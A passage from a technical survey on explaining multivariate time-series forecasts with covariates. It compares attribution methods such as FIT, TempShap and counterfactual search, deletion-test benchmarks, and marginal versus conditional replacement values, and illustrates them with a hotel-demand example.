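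FIT gives higher scores to values that its generator couldn't predict. If closures have been in force for weeks, the generator will predict that they continue, so today's value adds nothing and scores close to zero. A static covariate such as location can't receive a score at all. FIT is therefore better suited to intensive-care alarms than to hotel forecasts.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on simulated data in which the relevant input switched over time. FIT scored 0.798 at telling relevant cells from irrelevant ones, where 0.5 is chance, and the next best method scored 0.565. On an easier task with a single spike, several methods did nearly as well as FIT, and augmented occlusion did better on one of the two measures.

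FIT needs predicted probabilities, and Islam and Fox left it out of their comparison because it supports only classification. WinIT, a 2023 successor also designed for classifiers, accounts for delayed effects. Islam and Fox describe it as altering a whole window of values twice, once including the input being scored and once excluding it, and subtracting the results.

| Method | Replacement for a hidden input | Tested by its designers on |
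|---|---|---|
| TimeSHAP | Training average | Fraud classification |
| TsSHAP | None, as it explains an imitation | Forecasts of single series |
| Method of Hertel and colleagues | None, as the model runs without the input | Electricity load forecasts |
| Dynamask | Nearby values of the same series | Classification and a simple formula |
| ExtremalMask | Output of a second network | Classification |
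| FIT | Samples from a generator | Classification |

### TempShap: credit for reducing the error

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, designed a method for forecasts that separates time in the input window from time in the horizon. Its players are single cells, and a hidden cell takes the input's training average. The payoff is the negative squared error of one forecast step:

v(S) = −(actual value − forecast from the cells in S)²

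A positive Shapley value means that the cell made the forecast more accurate, and a negative one means that it made it less accurate.

In the hotel example, the forecast is 90 with neither covariate, 80 with closures alone, 82 with mobility alone and 68 with both. If the hotel then sells 60 rooms, adding both covariates reduces the squared error from 900 to 64. Closures get a credit of 460 and mobility 376, which add up to the improvement of 836. If the hotel sells 95 rooms, the covariates have made the forecast worse, and their credits are −380 and −324. The credits differ even though the inputs and the forecast are the same, because TempShap uses the outcome to calculate them. It therefore can't explain next week's forecast, but it can show a manager which inputs made last week's forecast worse.

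Zhao and colleagues used a weather dataset with 14 inputs over 24 hours. That makes 336 cells and 2³³⁶ coalitions, so TempShap has to sample. It starts with all cells hidden, reveals them one at a time in random order, and records each change in the payoff. It then repeats this in reverse order and averages the two results.

Using each random order together with its reverse removes a source of noise. The interaction between two cells is credited to whichever comes later. Each cell comes later in exactly one of the two orders, so averaging them gives each cell half of the interaction. Only the split of interactions among three or more cells still depends on the random order.

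For a forecaster that is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, a single pair of orders gives the exact answer. Revealing cell c always changes such a forecast by the same amount, q_c. If e₀ is the error with everything hidden, the payoff is

v(S) = −(e₀ − Σ q_c)²

Multiplying out the square gives only terms with one or two cells. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this on DLinear, a linear forecaster. One pair of orders matched their reference values to numerical precision, while two unrelated orders were off by 30–67%. For a recurrent network on transformer data, pairing reduced the error from 36% to 6%. Pairing didn't help with a transformer network that forecast exchange rates, where the estimates were still 26% off after 64 pairs.

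TempShap produces a value for every combination of input, past time step and forecast step. Averaging the absolute values over forecast steps shows when an input matters, and averaging them over past time steps shows how its influence changes across the forecast. Zhao and colleagues checked the first profile on simulated data where one input mattered only around step 9 of the window and another only around step 17. TempShap placed them at 9.4 and 16.4, while *GroupSegment-SHAP* placed them at 13.0 and 11.5 because its groups did not separate the two inputs. In another simulation, an effect shrank by 15% with every forecast step, and the second profile tracked this decline.

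Profiles on real data were less clear. Most inputs mattered about equally throughout the 24-step window, and no type of network consistently relied on more recent data than the others. In air temperature forecasts, potential temperature ranked first for the recurrent and transformer networks, but air density ranked first for DLinear.

The most useful result for covariates that move together comes from Zhao and colleagues, who gave a forecaster two redundant inputs, equally noisy copies of the signal that drove the target. They measured how much accuracy the forecaster lost when they hid both, then calculated what percentage of this loss each attribution method credited to the pair.

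| Correlation between the copies | TempShap | Hiding one cell at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% |

Hiding one cell at a time misses about half the value of near-copies because the forecaster can still use the other copy. At a correlation of 0.20, the difference between the methods is well within the variation between runs (standard deviations of 47 and 32 points).

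The advantage depends on using cells as players. When Zhao and colleagues computed exact Shapley values with whole inputs as players, the pair got 347% of its joint value, with a standard deviation of 124 points, and the two copies got unequal shares. They suggest that hiding one near-copy's full history while keeping the other creates inputs unlike any in the training data. Shapley values add up to the right total, but a pair's share depends on how the analyst defines the players.

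Zhao and colleagues also ran deletion tests, which remove inputs in order of attributed importance and measure how quickly the forecast gets worse. Across 27 combinations of dataset, network and training run, TempShap's ranking beat one-at-a-time hiding 26 times and PAX-TS, which makes small local changes to the input, 24 times. These tests replaced deleted cells with training averages, as TempShap does. When they instead used values that were likely given the remaining cells, TempShap beat one-at-a-time hiding only 11 times and PAX-TS only 3 times. With these replacements, a ranking by absolute Shapley values did best, and Zhao and colleagues leave the reason as an open problem.

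None of these experiments covers known-future covariates, since the players are all cells of the past window. An analyst could add next week's closure schedule as extra cells. They could also use the forecast itself as the payoff, so that TempShap explains a live forecast. Zhao and colleagues tried this only as a check, and it moved the average time at which the top input mattered by at most 0.3 steps.

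### Counterfactual explanations

A manager may care less about how the −22 divides than about what would have produced a better forecast. A counterfactual explanation answers this by searching for the smallest change in the inputs that gives a forecast the user wants. Wang and colleagues did this in 2023 with ForecastCF, which alters the history of a single series until the forecast falls within set bounds. Kinjo (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, alters the covariates instead, choosing new values that minimize

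Σₜ wₜ (wanted value − forecast)² + λ × distance from the actual covariates

The weights wₜ set which time steps matter most, and λ sets how much the user minds large changes. The forecaster runs one step at a time and feeds each forecast into the next, so an early change in a covariate can also change later demand forecasts.

The first hotel formula, 50 + 0.5 × last week's demand − 10 × closure index − 0.2 × mobility cut, gave a forecast of 72 rooms. If the manager wants 80 and only the closure index may change, a λ close to 0 lowers the index from 1 to 0.2. With λ = 100, the best compromise lowers it only to 0.6, which gives a forecast of 76.

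If both covariates may change, the answer depends on the units. With mobility in percentage points and λ close to 0, the index still drops to 0.2 and mobility barely changes, because a change of many points counts as a very large distance. With mobility as a fraction between 0 and 1, the index drops only to 0.84 and the mobility cut shrinks from 40% to 8%. Kinjo's distance includes a weight for each covariate and time step, so the user can choose how much each change counts. He also recommends searching only over covariates that someone can control, such as advertising but not the weather.

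Kinjo first tested the method on data simulated from a linear formula with coefficients of 0.2 and 0.5 for its two covariates. The suggested increases at the latest step averaged 0.72 and 1.72 over the series, a ratio close to that of the coefficients. In a second simulation, where the covariates mattered mainly through their squares, the average suggested changes were close to zero, although individual ones ranged from about −1.5 to 1.7. Averaging many counterfactuals can therefore make an influential covariate look irrelevant. With squares, an increase and a decrease can also be equally good answers, and Kinjo notes that complex models generally don't guarantee a unique solution.

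Kinjo's real example uses five years of monthly Google searches in Japanese for sake, Japanese cuisine and hot pot. To reach the target for sake, the method raised searches for cuisine steadily and searches for hot pot mainly at the end. He takes this to suggest that promoting Japanese cuisine over the long term would increase sake sales. But the data measure searches, not sales, and he notes that sake and hot pot follow similar seasons, so cold weather could be behind both. The result shows only which inputs would have raised this network's forecast.

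Kinjo explains past periods, for which the actual covariates are known. For a future period, the actual covariates aren't yet available to measure the distance from, so he suggests starting from their latest value, a recent average or a forecast. An announced closure schedule could also be the starting point.

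## Do explanations match what the forecaster uses? The evidence from deletion tests

An explanation can be convincing and still be wrong about the forecaster, so researchers test explanations by changing the inputs. A deletion test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, runs the forecaster again and measures how much the forecast changes. If it hardly changes, the forecaster either didn't rely on those inputs or could produce a similar forecast from the others. These tests come from work on image and text classifiers, where researchers measure the change in the probability of one class. A forecast is a list of numbers, so researchers first have to decide how to measure a change in it.

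### Measuring a change in a forecast

For two forecasts a and b that cover the same H days, the simplest distance is the average absolute difference:

d(a, b) = (1/H) Σₕ |aₕ − bₕ|

Taking absolute values keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. If removing an input raises Saturday's forecast by 10 rooms and lowers Sunday's by 10, the plain average change is zero, but d is 10.

The deletion test replaces inputs one at a time, starting with the one ranked most important, and plots how far the forecast moves from the original. If the ranking is good, the curve rises quickly. The insertion test starts with every input replaced and restores them in the same order, so with a good ranking the distance from the original forecast falls quickly.

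Two other measures look only at the top k inputs:

comprehensiveness = d(original, forecast without the top k) / d(original, forecast with everything replaced)
sufficiency = d(original, forecast from the top k alone) / d(original, forecast with everything replaced)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because low sufficiency, despite the name, means the top k inputs nearly reproduce the forecast on their own. Some researchers leave out the division. Zheng and colleagues keep it and subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness to get a single score, which is 1 for an explanation that selects every input and −1 for one that selects none.

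An exactly correct attribution can get a negative score, as the first hotel formula shows. The formula forecast 72 rooms, 14 below the 86 it gives for average inputs, and the exact shares of that gap were −5 for last week's demand, −5 for closures and −4 for mobility. Suppose k = 1 and the explanation ranks closures first. Replacing the closure index with its average moves the forecast by 5 rooms, so comprehensiveness is 5/14 = 0.36. Keeping the closure index and replacing the other two inputs with their averages moves the forecast by 9 rooms, so sufficiency is 9/14 = 0.64. The score is therefore −0.29.

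If a forecaster adds up the effects of its inputs and those effects all have the same sign, the score is 2s − 1, where s is the top k inputs' share of the gap. The score is positive only if those inputs account for more than half of the gap. A negative score can therefore mean that the ranking is wrong, or that the forecaster relies a little on many inputs.

### Benchmarks from 2020 to 2024

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested ten explanation methods on synthetic data in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. Each series had 50 inputs over 50 time steps, and only some cells (one input at one time step) indicated which of two classes the series belonged to. Because they knew which cells these were, they could measure precision (the share of highlighted cells that were informative) and recall (the share of informative cells that were highlighted).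 They also measured the fall in accuracy after deletion. They reported results only for networks that classified more than 95% of cases correctly.

Many rankings were barely better than random order. The methods often found the right time steps but then highlighted nearly every input at those steps. This would be a serious failure in explaining a forecaster that uses covariates, because the manager would learn that last Saturday mattered but not whether closures or demand made it matter.

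Ismail and colleagues also found that, in most cases, the methods whose top-ranked cells caused the steepest fall in accuracy when deleted had the lowest precision and recall. A steep fall therefore doesn't show that a method found the right inputs. If accuracy barely falls, the method may still have found the right ones, because the network may have enough informative cells left.

All of this work concerned classifiers. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020) adapted the tests to forecasts in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*. One of their measures is the average change in the forecast as the ten most important cells are deleted one by one. Increases and decreases can cancel out in this average, so they scored the inputs credited with raising the forecast separately from those credited with lowering it. Even so, if an input raises Saturday's forecast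 and lowers Sunday's, its effects can still cancel out. Their other measure is the percentage of inputs they had to delete before the forecast changed by 10%, where a lower percentage is better.

One of the two datasets was the daily sales of a drugstore chain, with promotions, holidays and customer numbers among the inputs. For a forecaster made of decision trees, one test deleted inputs in the order each method ranked them, starting with those credited with raising the forecast. When inputs were deleted in random order instead, 61.1% of them had to be deleted to reach the 10% change. Occlusion, which replaces one input at a time, needed 23.2% when the replacement was the input's average over the whole series and 26.3% when it was the average over the window. Shapley values needed 15.0%.

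For a recurrent network on the same data, the two measures disagreed. Deleting the ten inputs that Shapley values ranked highest changed the forecast more than deleting occlusion's top ten (0.095 against 0.085), but occlusion reached the 10% change after fewer deletions (9.3% of inputs against 11.7%). Ozyegen and colleagues recommend choosing the measure according to whether the user cares about a few top inputs or the whole ranking. When the measures disagree, reporting only one lets researchers choose which method looks better.

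Later comparisons found no consistently best method either. In *Time to Focus*, Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) ran insertion tests on classifiers, adding values back to series of zeros. On a face-detection dataset, guided backpropagation, a gradient method, needed 2% of the values to restore 90% of the original predictions, while integrated gradients needed 63%. On handwriting data, integrated gradients did better, needing 12% of the values compared with 17% for guided backpropagation. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) also begin by noting that these methods give different results on the same task.

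Islam and Fox ran the broadest of these tests on forecasts, with eleven explanation methods and five modern forecasters. The forecasters predicted the next 24 hours of electricity use or road traffic from the past 96 hours of the series and four calendar covariates: month, day, hour and day of the week. Islam and Fox deleted the top 5%, 7.5%, 10% and 15% of cells, or kept only those cells, and averaged the absolute change in the forecast. The table shows four methods on the electricity data for the most accurate forecaster, a transformer network. Islam and Fox didn't divide by the change from replacing every cell, so the numbers are comparable only within a column.

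| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Islam and Fox's own method | 12.7 | 14.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.1 | 24.8 |
| Occlusion | 10.7 | 16.3 |
| Dynamask (learned masks) | 3.9 | 20.5 |

Integrated gradients had the best comprehensiveness of all eleven methods here, so it would have ranked first in a study that ran only deletions, but it also had the worst sufficiency. Removing the cells it ranked highest disrupted the forecast badly, yet those cells alone were far from enough to reproduce it.

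Plain occlusion ranked second on both forecasting datasets, behind Islam and Fox's own method, and Dynamask ranked last. This result counts against the more elaborate methods, which their designers had tested mostly on classifiers and simple simulated data. But the test is weak evidence about how well the methods handle covariates, because it pools the calendar cells with the past load. A method could misjudge the hour and the weekday completely and still score well if it ranked the past load correctly.

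### The matched-budget comparison

The tests described so far compare explanations produced after training. Zheng and colleagues also included explanations that forecasters produce themselves, so their comparison is the most relevant to the dispute between the four approaches. They published it in July 2026 with IB-Forecast, their own forecaster, whose gates block most of the history window.

The deletion tests used 1,024 test windows per dataset, each with 96 past steps and 96 steps to forecast. For each window, every explanation could select only as many values as IB-Forecast's own mask let through, on average 13.9% to 20.4% of the window, so none could score well just by selecting more. The tests replaced deleted values with the usual value for that time of day, as IB-Forecast does for a closed gate, or with the window's mean. Each window's level and scale stayed at their original values.

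The table gives comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. The first six rows explain IB-Forecast. In the last three, each forecaster explains its own forecasts.

| Explanation | Electricity transformer 1, hourly | Electricity transformer 1, every 15 minutes | Weather station |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's mask | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| Occlusion | 0.820 | 0.637 | 0.703 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.567 | 0.547 | 0.768 |
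| Dynamask | 0.310 | 0.216 | 0.389 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.292 | 0.148 | 0.260 |
| Random ranking | −0.682 | −0.547 | −0.591 |
| DLinear's own weights | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| PatchDecomp's own terms | −0.211 | −0.165 | 0.408 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer's own weights | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

IB-Forecast's lead over the methods in the rows below it is largely built into its design. With the level, scale and seasonal profile fixed, a stretch behind a closed gate can affect the forecast only by changing which gates open. IB-Forecast's sufficiency on the hourly data was 0.069 rather than zero, probably because the gate network chooses gates again when the researchers alter its input. The comparison does confirm that the gates work and that a user learns more from reading the mask than from running a separate explainer.

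Those rows also show how well post-hoc methods recover the inputs a network actually selects, which is rarely measured. Occlusion found most of them on the hourly data. The learned masks did poorly even after 500 optimization steps per batch, although Zheng and colleagues gave Dynamask the same replacement values as the test. Integrated gradients were at a disadvantage. Gradients can't pass through an on/off gate, so Zheng and colleagues computed them on a softened copy of the network, in which each gate lets through a fraction of its input, while occlusion ran on the original network.

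### Is the comparison fair to the Temporal Fusion Transformer?

The network's weights don't directly rate individual cells, so Zheng and colleagues had to construct a rating. The appendix gives the recipe:

importance of input j at time t = attention to time t, averaged over heads and forecast steps × selection weight of input j at time t

Both numbers come from the network, and Lim and colleagues, who designed it, present both as interpretable but report them separately. The product of the two assumes that attention to last Saturday is attention to that day's own data, which is doubtful because the recurrent layer has already mixed data from different days before attention is applied. The product also averages over the forecast horizon, so it underrates a cell that matters only for tomorrow's forecast.

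Zheng and colleagues tested the network as a competitor to their own model, but they tuned both on validation data for each dataset, so there is no sign of neglect. A more important objection is that, as in the accuracy comparison, the network ran without its parts for static and known-future covariates, so its selection weights could only choose among series that were both inputs and targets. The result therefore provides no evidence on whether a weight of 0.170 for future promotions is faithful.

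The strongest defence of selection weights is that a low score may reflect widely spread influence, not a wrong attribution. The weights are never exactly zero, and Lim and colleagues did not claim that the top 14% of cells would reproduce the forecast. DLinear forecasts with a weighted sum of past values, so its attribution is exact, yet it scored 0.387 on the hourly data and 0.838 on the weather data. Zheng and colleagues conclude that its influence is spread over the whole window. The random ranking scores as the 2s − 1 rule predicts. On the weather data, a random 20.4% of the window should account for about 20.4% of the gap, which gives 2 × 0.204 − 1 = −0.59, and the measured score was −0.591.

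This defence explains a score of −0.2 or −0.3, but not −1.478, which is worse than the −1 for selecting nothing. That score is a comprehensiveness of 0.798 minus a sufficiency of 2.276. Removing the top-rated cells moved the forecast a long way, so the weights did find cells that mattered. But keeping only those cells moved the forecast more than twice as far as replacing every cell, probably because the network had never been trained on inputs with a few real values surrounded by averages. IB-Forecast, by contrast, was trained on partly masked windows throughout.

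The result for PatchDecomp, the additive forecaster, has a different weakness. PatchDecomp's terms add up to the whole forecast, while the test measures how the forecast changes when part of the input is replaced with a reference value, here the window's mean. If a stretch of input already equals the mean, replacing it changes nothing, but its term can still be large because the network's encoding of it needn't be zero.

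Zheng and colleagues' synthetic series with planted events make it possible to test explanations without deleting any inputs. The events were short pulses or longer ramps. The table shows how often each explanation ranked the planted positions above others, where random ranking would score 0.5.

| Planted event | IB-Forecast | Occlusion on IB-Forecast | PatchDecomp | Temporal Fusion Transformer |
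|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 0.912 | 0.891 | 0.900 | 0.549 |
| Pulse with a noisy copy elsewhere | 0.878 | 0.827 | 0.815 | 0.493 |
| Ramp | 0.689 | 0.650 | 0.554 | 0.515 |

PatchDecomp did almost as well as IB-Forecast on the plain pulse, so its negative scores above are weak evidence against its terms. Zheng and colleagues attribute its lower score on the second row to its forecaster using the noisy copy. If so, highlighting the copy was faithful, and the test lowered PatchDecomp's score for describing the model correctly. The Temporal Fusion Transformer stayed near chance on all three rows, which suggests that the product of its weights is poor at identifying which individual cells matter, even without deletion. These results don't show whether its selection weights, averaged over time, rank whole covariates correctly.

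### A sales forecaster with 174,685 series

Only one of these studies examines the kind of covariate a manager would ask about. In September 2026, Kechyn tested explanations of his grocery sales network, whose inputs include past promotion flags as well as past sales.

Kechyn's method starts with every input at a reference value and reveals named groups of inputs in a fixed order, for example the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and then promotions. Each group's contribution is the change in the forecast when that group is revealed. The contributions add up to the full change, but they depend on the order, as they did in the hotel forecaster with an interaction. Kechyn acknowledges this and settles on one order. With three groups there are only 2³ = 8 combinations to run, so he could have averaged over all the orders with little extra computation.

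He chose this method because computing a gradient-based Shapley estimate for each cell and summing the estimates within each group gave misleading results. Small groups could get almost no attribution. For an item that was nearly always on promotion, the sum made it look as if the model ignored promotions.

Kechyn then ran deletion and insertion tests on 30 series chosen at random from all 174,685. He defined the gap as the difference between the curve for the attributed order and the curve for a random order.

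| Test | Mean gap | Standard deviation between series | p-value | Mean gap over five random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 | 0.216–0.263 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.003 | 0.269–0.284 |

On average, the ranking clearly beat random order, but the spread of the gap between series was at least as large as its mean. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the ranking would do worse than random order on nearly one series in five in the deletion test and about one in four in the insertion test. Kechyn states that the result holds for the population of series, not for each one. A store manager looking at the explanation for one item therefore can't tell whether the ranking beats random order for that item.

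A bigger problem is that the tests almost certainly scored a gradient-based Shapley ranking, the same kind of estimate that Kechyn had rejected for groups. He presents the gaps as evidence for his sequential contributions, but those give one number per group, and the tests need a ranking of single input positions. His results also vary with the random seed of the "SHAP background", the sample of reference inputs for the gradient-based estimate, whereas the sequential method uses a single fixed reference. The sequential contributions are real differences between forecasts, so they are accurate for the chosen order, but nobody has tested whether they would be similar under another order.

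Kechyn also asked how much the model relies on promotions. For each of 40 series with promotions on 15% to 85% of days, he divided the average absolute attribution on promotion days by the average on other days. The median ratio was 1.02 and the mean was 2.70, and about 20% of series had a ratio above 2. He concluded that promotions contribute little to the forecast for most series.

The ratio doesn't support that conclusion if the attributions are those of the promotion flags. If a model adds w units of sales for a promotion and the flag averages m in the reference data, the flag's attribution is w × (1 − m) on a promotion day and −w × m on any other day. The ratio of the absolute values is (1 − m)/m, which doesn't depend on w. With m = 0.5, the ratio is 1 whether a promotion adds one unit or a thousand. The small gain in accuracy from adding the flags is better evidence that they matter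 little on average. Switching the flags on and off and recording the change in each forecast would be a more direct test.

### Why a good score can mean little

The first problem is that the explanation and the test may share a reference value. Zheng and colleagues present this as an advantage, since IB-Forecast and the test then represent an absent input in the same way. But the test then partly checks whether the two calculations use the same convention. For example, TempShap's ranking nearly always beat one-at-a-time hiding when the test used TempShap's replacement values, but lost more often than it won when the test used other values.

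Using the same reference value in the explainer and the deletion test is especially harmful for covariates that rarely change. As with Dynamask, replacing a closure index that stayed at 1 with its average over the window deletes nothing. An explainer with that reference will give closures no credit, and a deletion test with the same reference will also show no effect. The same happens with every static covariate.

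Random order is also a very weak baseline. Forecasts usually depend most on recent values, and Islam and Fox's examples show the highest importance at the latest hour and at the same hour one day earlier. A ranking that lists the latest days first, without using the forecaster, would probably beat random order on most series. Kechyn's 180 input positions are half sales and half promotion flags, so a ranking could order the sales sensibly and the flags at random and still significantly beat random order. Comparisons with a recency ranking or another explainer are more informative.

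Finally, an explanation can score well by selecting too many inputs. Without the budget term, which keeps IB-Forecast from opening every gate, the score rose from 0.959 to a perfect 1.0. Zheng and colleagues call this score vacuous because the mask excludes nothing. Partial over-selection is harder to notice. Without the seasonal profile, the network opened 24.2% of its gates instead of 13.6% and scored 0.999, although its squared error was 10% higher. A score is informative only when reported with the number of inputs selected, preferably for several values of k.

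### A test that would settle it for covariates

A hotel chain can't learn from these experiments whether an explanation correctly credits location, mobility and next month's closure schedule. A suitable test would use a forecaster that takes all three kinds of covariate, and it would remove whole covariates instead of single cells. Removing closures, for example, would remove both their past values and their announced future values. With seven covariates there are only 128 combinations, so researchers could run them all, as Hertel and colleagues did for electricity load.

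Running them all also solves the problem that built-in explanations describe different forecasters. For each forecaster, the researchers would know the best score that any ranking could reach and the average score of all rankings, and could rescale:

rescaled score = (score − average score) / (best score − average score)

In the first hotel formula with k = 1, ranking last week's demand or closures first scores −2/7 and ranking mobility first scores −3/7, for an average of −1/3. After rescaling, the two correct rankings score 1 and the wrong one scores −2. Rescaling therefore keeps the exact attribution from looking like a failure just because the formula spreads its reliance over three inputs.

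The replacement values should be familiar to a manager, such as a week without closures or the location of another hotel in the chain. The researchers should repeat the test with several such values and report any explanation whose rank depends on which value they use.

This would still leave one gap, because when covariates move together, removing one can have little effect if the other carries similar information. To close it, researchers could train two networks on the same bookings, replacing mobility with a constant in one and closures with a constant in the other. Since closures and mobility moved together in the past, the two networks would forecast about equally well. The explainer would receive the real values of both covariates, and the researchers would know which one each network never used. An explanation that attributes any of the forecast to mobility in the network that never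 received it would be wrong, whatever its deletion score.

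## What replaces a covariate that is taken away

Attributions and deletion tests both depend on the value that replaces a missing input. Both compare a forecast with one made without a given input, but most forecasting models can't run with an input missing, so the analyst has to supply a value. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) point out in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that asking how responsible an input is for an output makes sense only once we specify what the input should have been instead.

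### Zero, averages and real weeks

The first hotel formula was 50 + 0.5 × last week's demand − 10 × closure index − 0.2 × mobility cut, and it forecast 72 rooms for a week with full closure and a 40% cut in mobility. Suppose full closure was already in force last week and the index averages 0.8 at this time of year. The table replaces only the closure index and leaves the other inputs at today's values.

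| Replacement for today's index of 1 | Value | Closures' share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | How does this forecast differ from one with no closures? |
| Training average | 0.5 | −5 | How does it differ from one with average closures? |
| Last week's value | 1 | 0 | What have closures changed since last week? |
| Seasonal profile | 0.8 | −2 | What is unusual about closures for the time of year? |
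| Value likely given the mobility cut | 1 | 0 | What do closures add once we know mobility? |

All five shares are correct for the formula. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), which attributes changes in business figures, recommends the previous period as a natural reference for month-on-month and year-on-year comparisons. If one period is too noisy, the analyst can average over many ordinary periods or over draws from a model of trend and season.

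Zero is a real state for this index, meaning that everything is open. Some other policy scales have no zero, such as a travel-advice scale that runs from 1 (travel normally) to 4 (do not travel). A network's output at 0 would then be an extrapolation to a policy that cannot exist. If an analyst records mobility as a percentage of normal rather than a percentage cut, zero means that nobody left home.

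Standardizing the inputs changes the meaning of zero again. Most neural forecasters receive each input with its mean subtracted, so zero becomes the training average, as Zhao and colleagues note for TempShap. If half the hotel's training weeks had full closure and half had none, the average is 0.5, a value that no training week had.

Averaging the input can also give a different share from averaging the forecasts. Suppose a network lowers its forecast by 20 rooms whenever the index is above 0.7. Replacing today's 1 with 0.5 gives closures a share of −20, because the network treats 0.5 like an open week. If we instead insert the index from each training week and average the forecasts, the share is −10, because half of those weeks were closed. Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches on their own networks. The average time at which an input mattered differed by at most 1.4 steps out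 of 24, which is reassuring about timing but doesn't test the size of the shares.

Replacing a covariate with zero can hide its influence when zero is also one of its real values. Hertel and colleagues set their holiday flag to 1 on Sundays and public holidays and to 0 on all other days. Replacing the flag with 0 during a run of ordinary working days would change nothing, so the flag would get no credit for indicating that demand will be normal. They avoid this problem by withholding the flag instead. For gaps in past load, Chronos-2 sets the missing value to zero internally but adds a marker that distinguishes it from a measured zero.

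Withholding an input is safe only if the model was trained on incomplete inputs. Otherwise, the model could behave arbitrarily when an input is missing. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* therefore hides each group of covariates and each past day with a 50% chance during training. This usually isn't an option when a chain wants to explain a forecaster it already uses.

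The choice of reference can also change which input looks most important. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) demonstrates this by applying integrated gradients to the Lorenz system, a chaotic system of three equations, and comparing a fixed reference with real states close to the one being explained. It warns that a variable may look important simply because it is the furthest from the reference. An analyst who is unsure which value to use can try many, as *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) did for classifiers with a grid of constants from −2 to 2 on standardized data.

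### Three formulas with identical forecasts

Choosing a replacement is hardest when covariates are correlated. Marginal replacement draws the missing input from all training weeks, regardless of the remaining inputs. Conditional replacement draws it only from weeks whose remaining inputs resemble today's.

In the hotel's training data, the mobility cut was always 40 times the closure index, and last week's demand was independent of both. Three formulas therefore give the same forecast for every real week. Each adds the closure and mobility terms below to 50 + 0.5 × last week's demand. The table gives the Shapley values of closures and mobility for today's forecast.

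| Formula | Coefficients (closures, mobility) | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −10, −0.2 | −5, −4 | −4.5, −4.5 |
| Closures only | −18, 0 | −9, 0 | −4.5, −4.5 |
| Mobility only | 0, −0.45 | 0, −9 | −4.5, −4.5 |

The marginal column is, as before, each coefficient times the input's distance from its average.

For the conditional column, we start from the average forecast of 86. If we reveal full closure first, we also know that mobility fell by 40%, because it did in every week with full closure. The expected forecast drops to 77 under all three formulas, so closures get −9, and revealing mobility afterwards adds nothing. In the opposite order, mobility gets −9 and closures get 0. Averaged over both orders, each gets −4.5. Last week's demand gets −5 throughout.

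Marginal replacement evaluates the formulas on weeks that never happened, such as one with full closure and normal travel. If the previous week's demand was 80, the three formulas forecast 80, 72 and 90 rooms for such a week. The marginal shares differ only because these forecasts differ, and past bookings cannot show which forecast is right.

### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal replacement is right in principle. The method behind SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, was defined with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement only as an approximation. They wanted to stop others from bringing that approximation closer to conditional replacement.

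A real quantity, such as actual closures, is different from the number that a user feeds into the program to represent it. The program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the real quantities affect one another. Setting one input by hand doesn't change the others, so we should average over their usual values without conditioning on the one we set. This is why many papers call marginal replacement "interventional", although the intervention is on the program and not on the government's policy.

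Their simplest example is a program that returns its first input and ignores its second. The two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 equally often. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average. Conditional replacement credits each input with ¼, so the ignored input gets half the credit, while marginal replacement gives it none.

Marginal replacement may also be easier to understand. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a 2026 audit, analysts rated several versions of Shapley values and found the clearest was the one that draws each missing input independently of all the others. That version also produces impossible combinations of inputs most often, so its clarity is not evidence that it is accurate.

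### The case for conditional replacement

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that a neural network was never trained on impossible combinations, so its output for them may be erratic. They tested this with an outlier detector on synthetic records with 20 inputs each. In normal records, all 20 inputs are noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five are readings of the opposite value, so a correct explanation must give those five the largest shares.

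Explanations with marginal replacement failed this test about a quarter of the time when there was little noise, and two-thirds of the time at the highest noise level. Explanations with conditional replacement failed far less often. Marginal replacement mixes inputs from different records, which creates new outliers that the program then detects. The researchers knew the exact conditional distributions because they had generated the data, but a hotel analyst would not know them.

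Marginal replacement can also help conceal what a model relies on. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further to hide its dependence on sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of people, but its marginal Shapley value for sex fell to zero. The two networks had similar conditional Shapley values. A software vendor who had promised not to use closures could likewise supply the mobility-only formula, which has a marginal share of 0 for closures but makes the same forecasts as the closures-only formula.

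However, conditional values are hard to estimate. Zhao and colleagues used a Gaussian model to fill in deleted cells from the remaining ones, and in 22 of 72 checks on electricity transformer data, its estimates were worse than the training averages. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) instead uses large pretrained models for data tables. Withholding a covariate probably gives a similar result to conditional replacement without estimating these values, because a foundation model that receives mobility but not closures can use mobility as a proxy for closures. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* withholds covariates partly because replacement values can create unrealistic combinations.

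*RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise that uses marginal replacement but rejects combinations far from the data. A classifier decides which combinations to reject, so the shares may depend on how good the classifier is. For the hotel, this method would again give −4.5 to each covariate, because it would reject any mobility cut other than 40% with full closure.

### True to the model, true to the data

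Chen and colleagues argue that each kind of replacement suits a different purpose. They call marginal attributions "true to the model" and conditional ones "true to the data", and they tested both in two settings.

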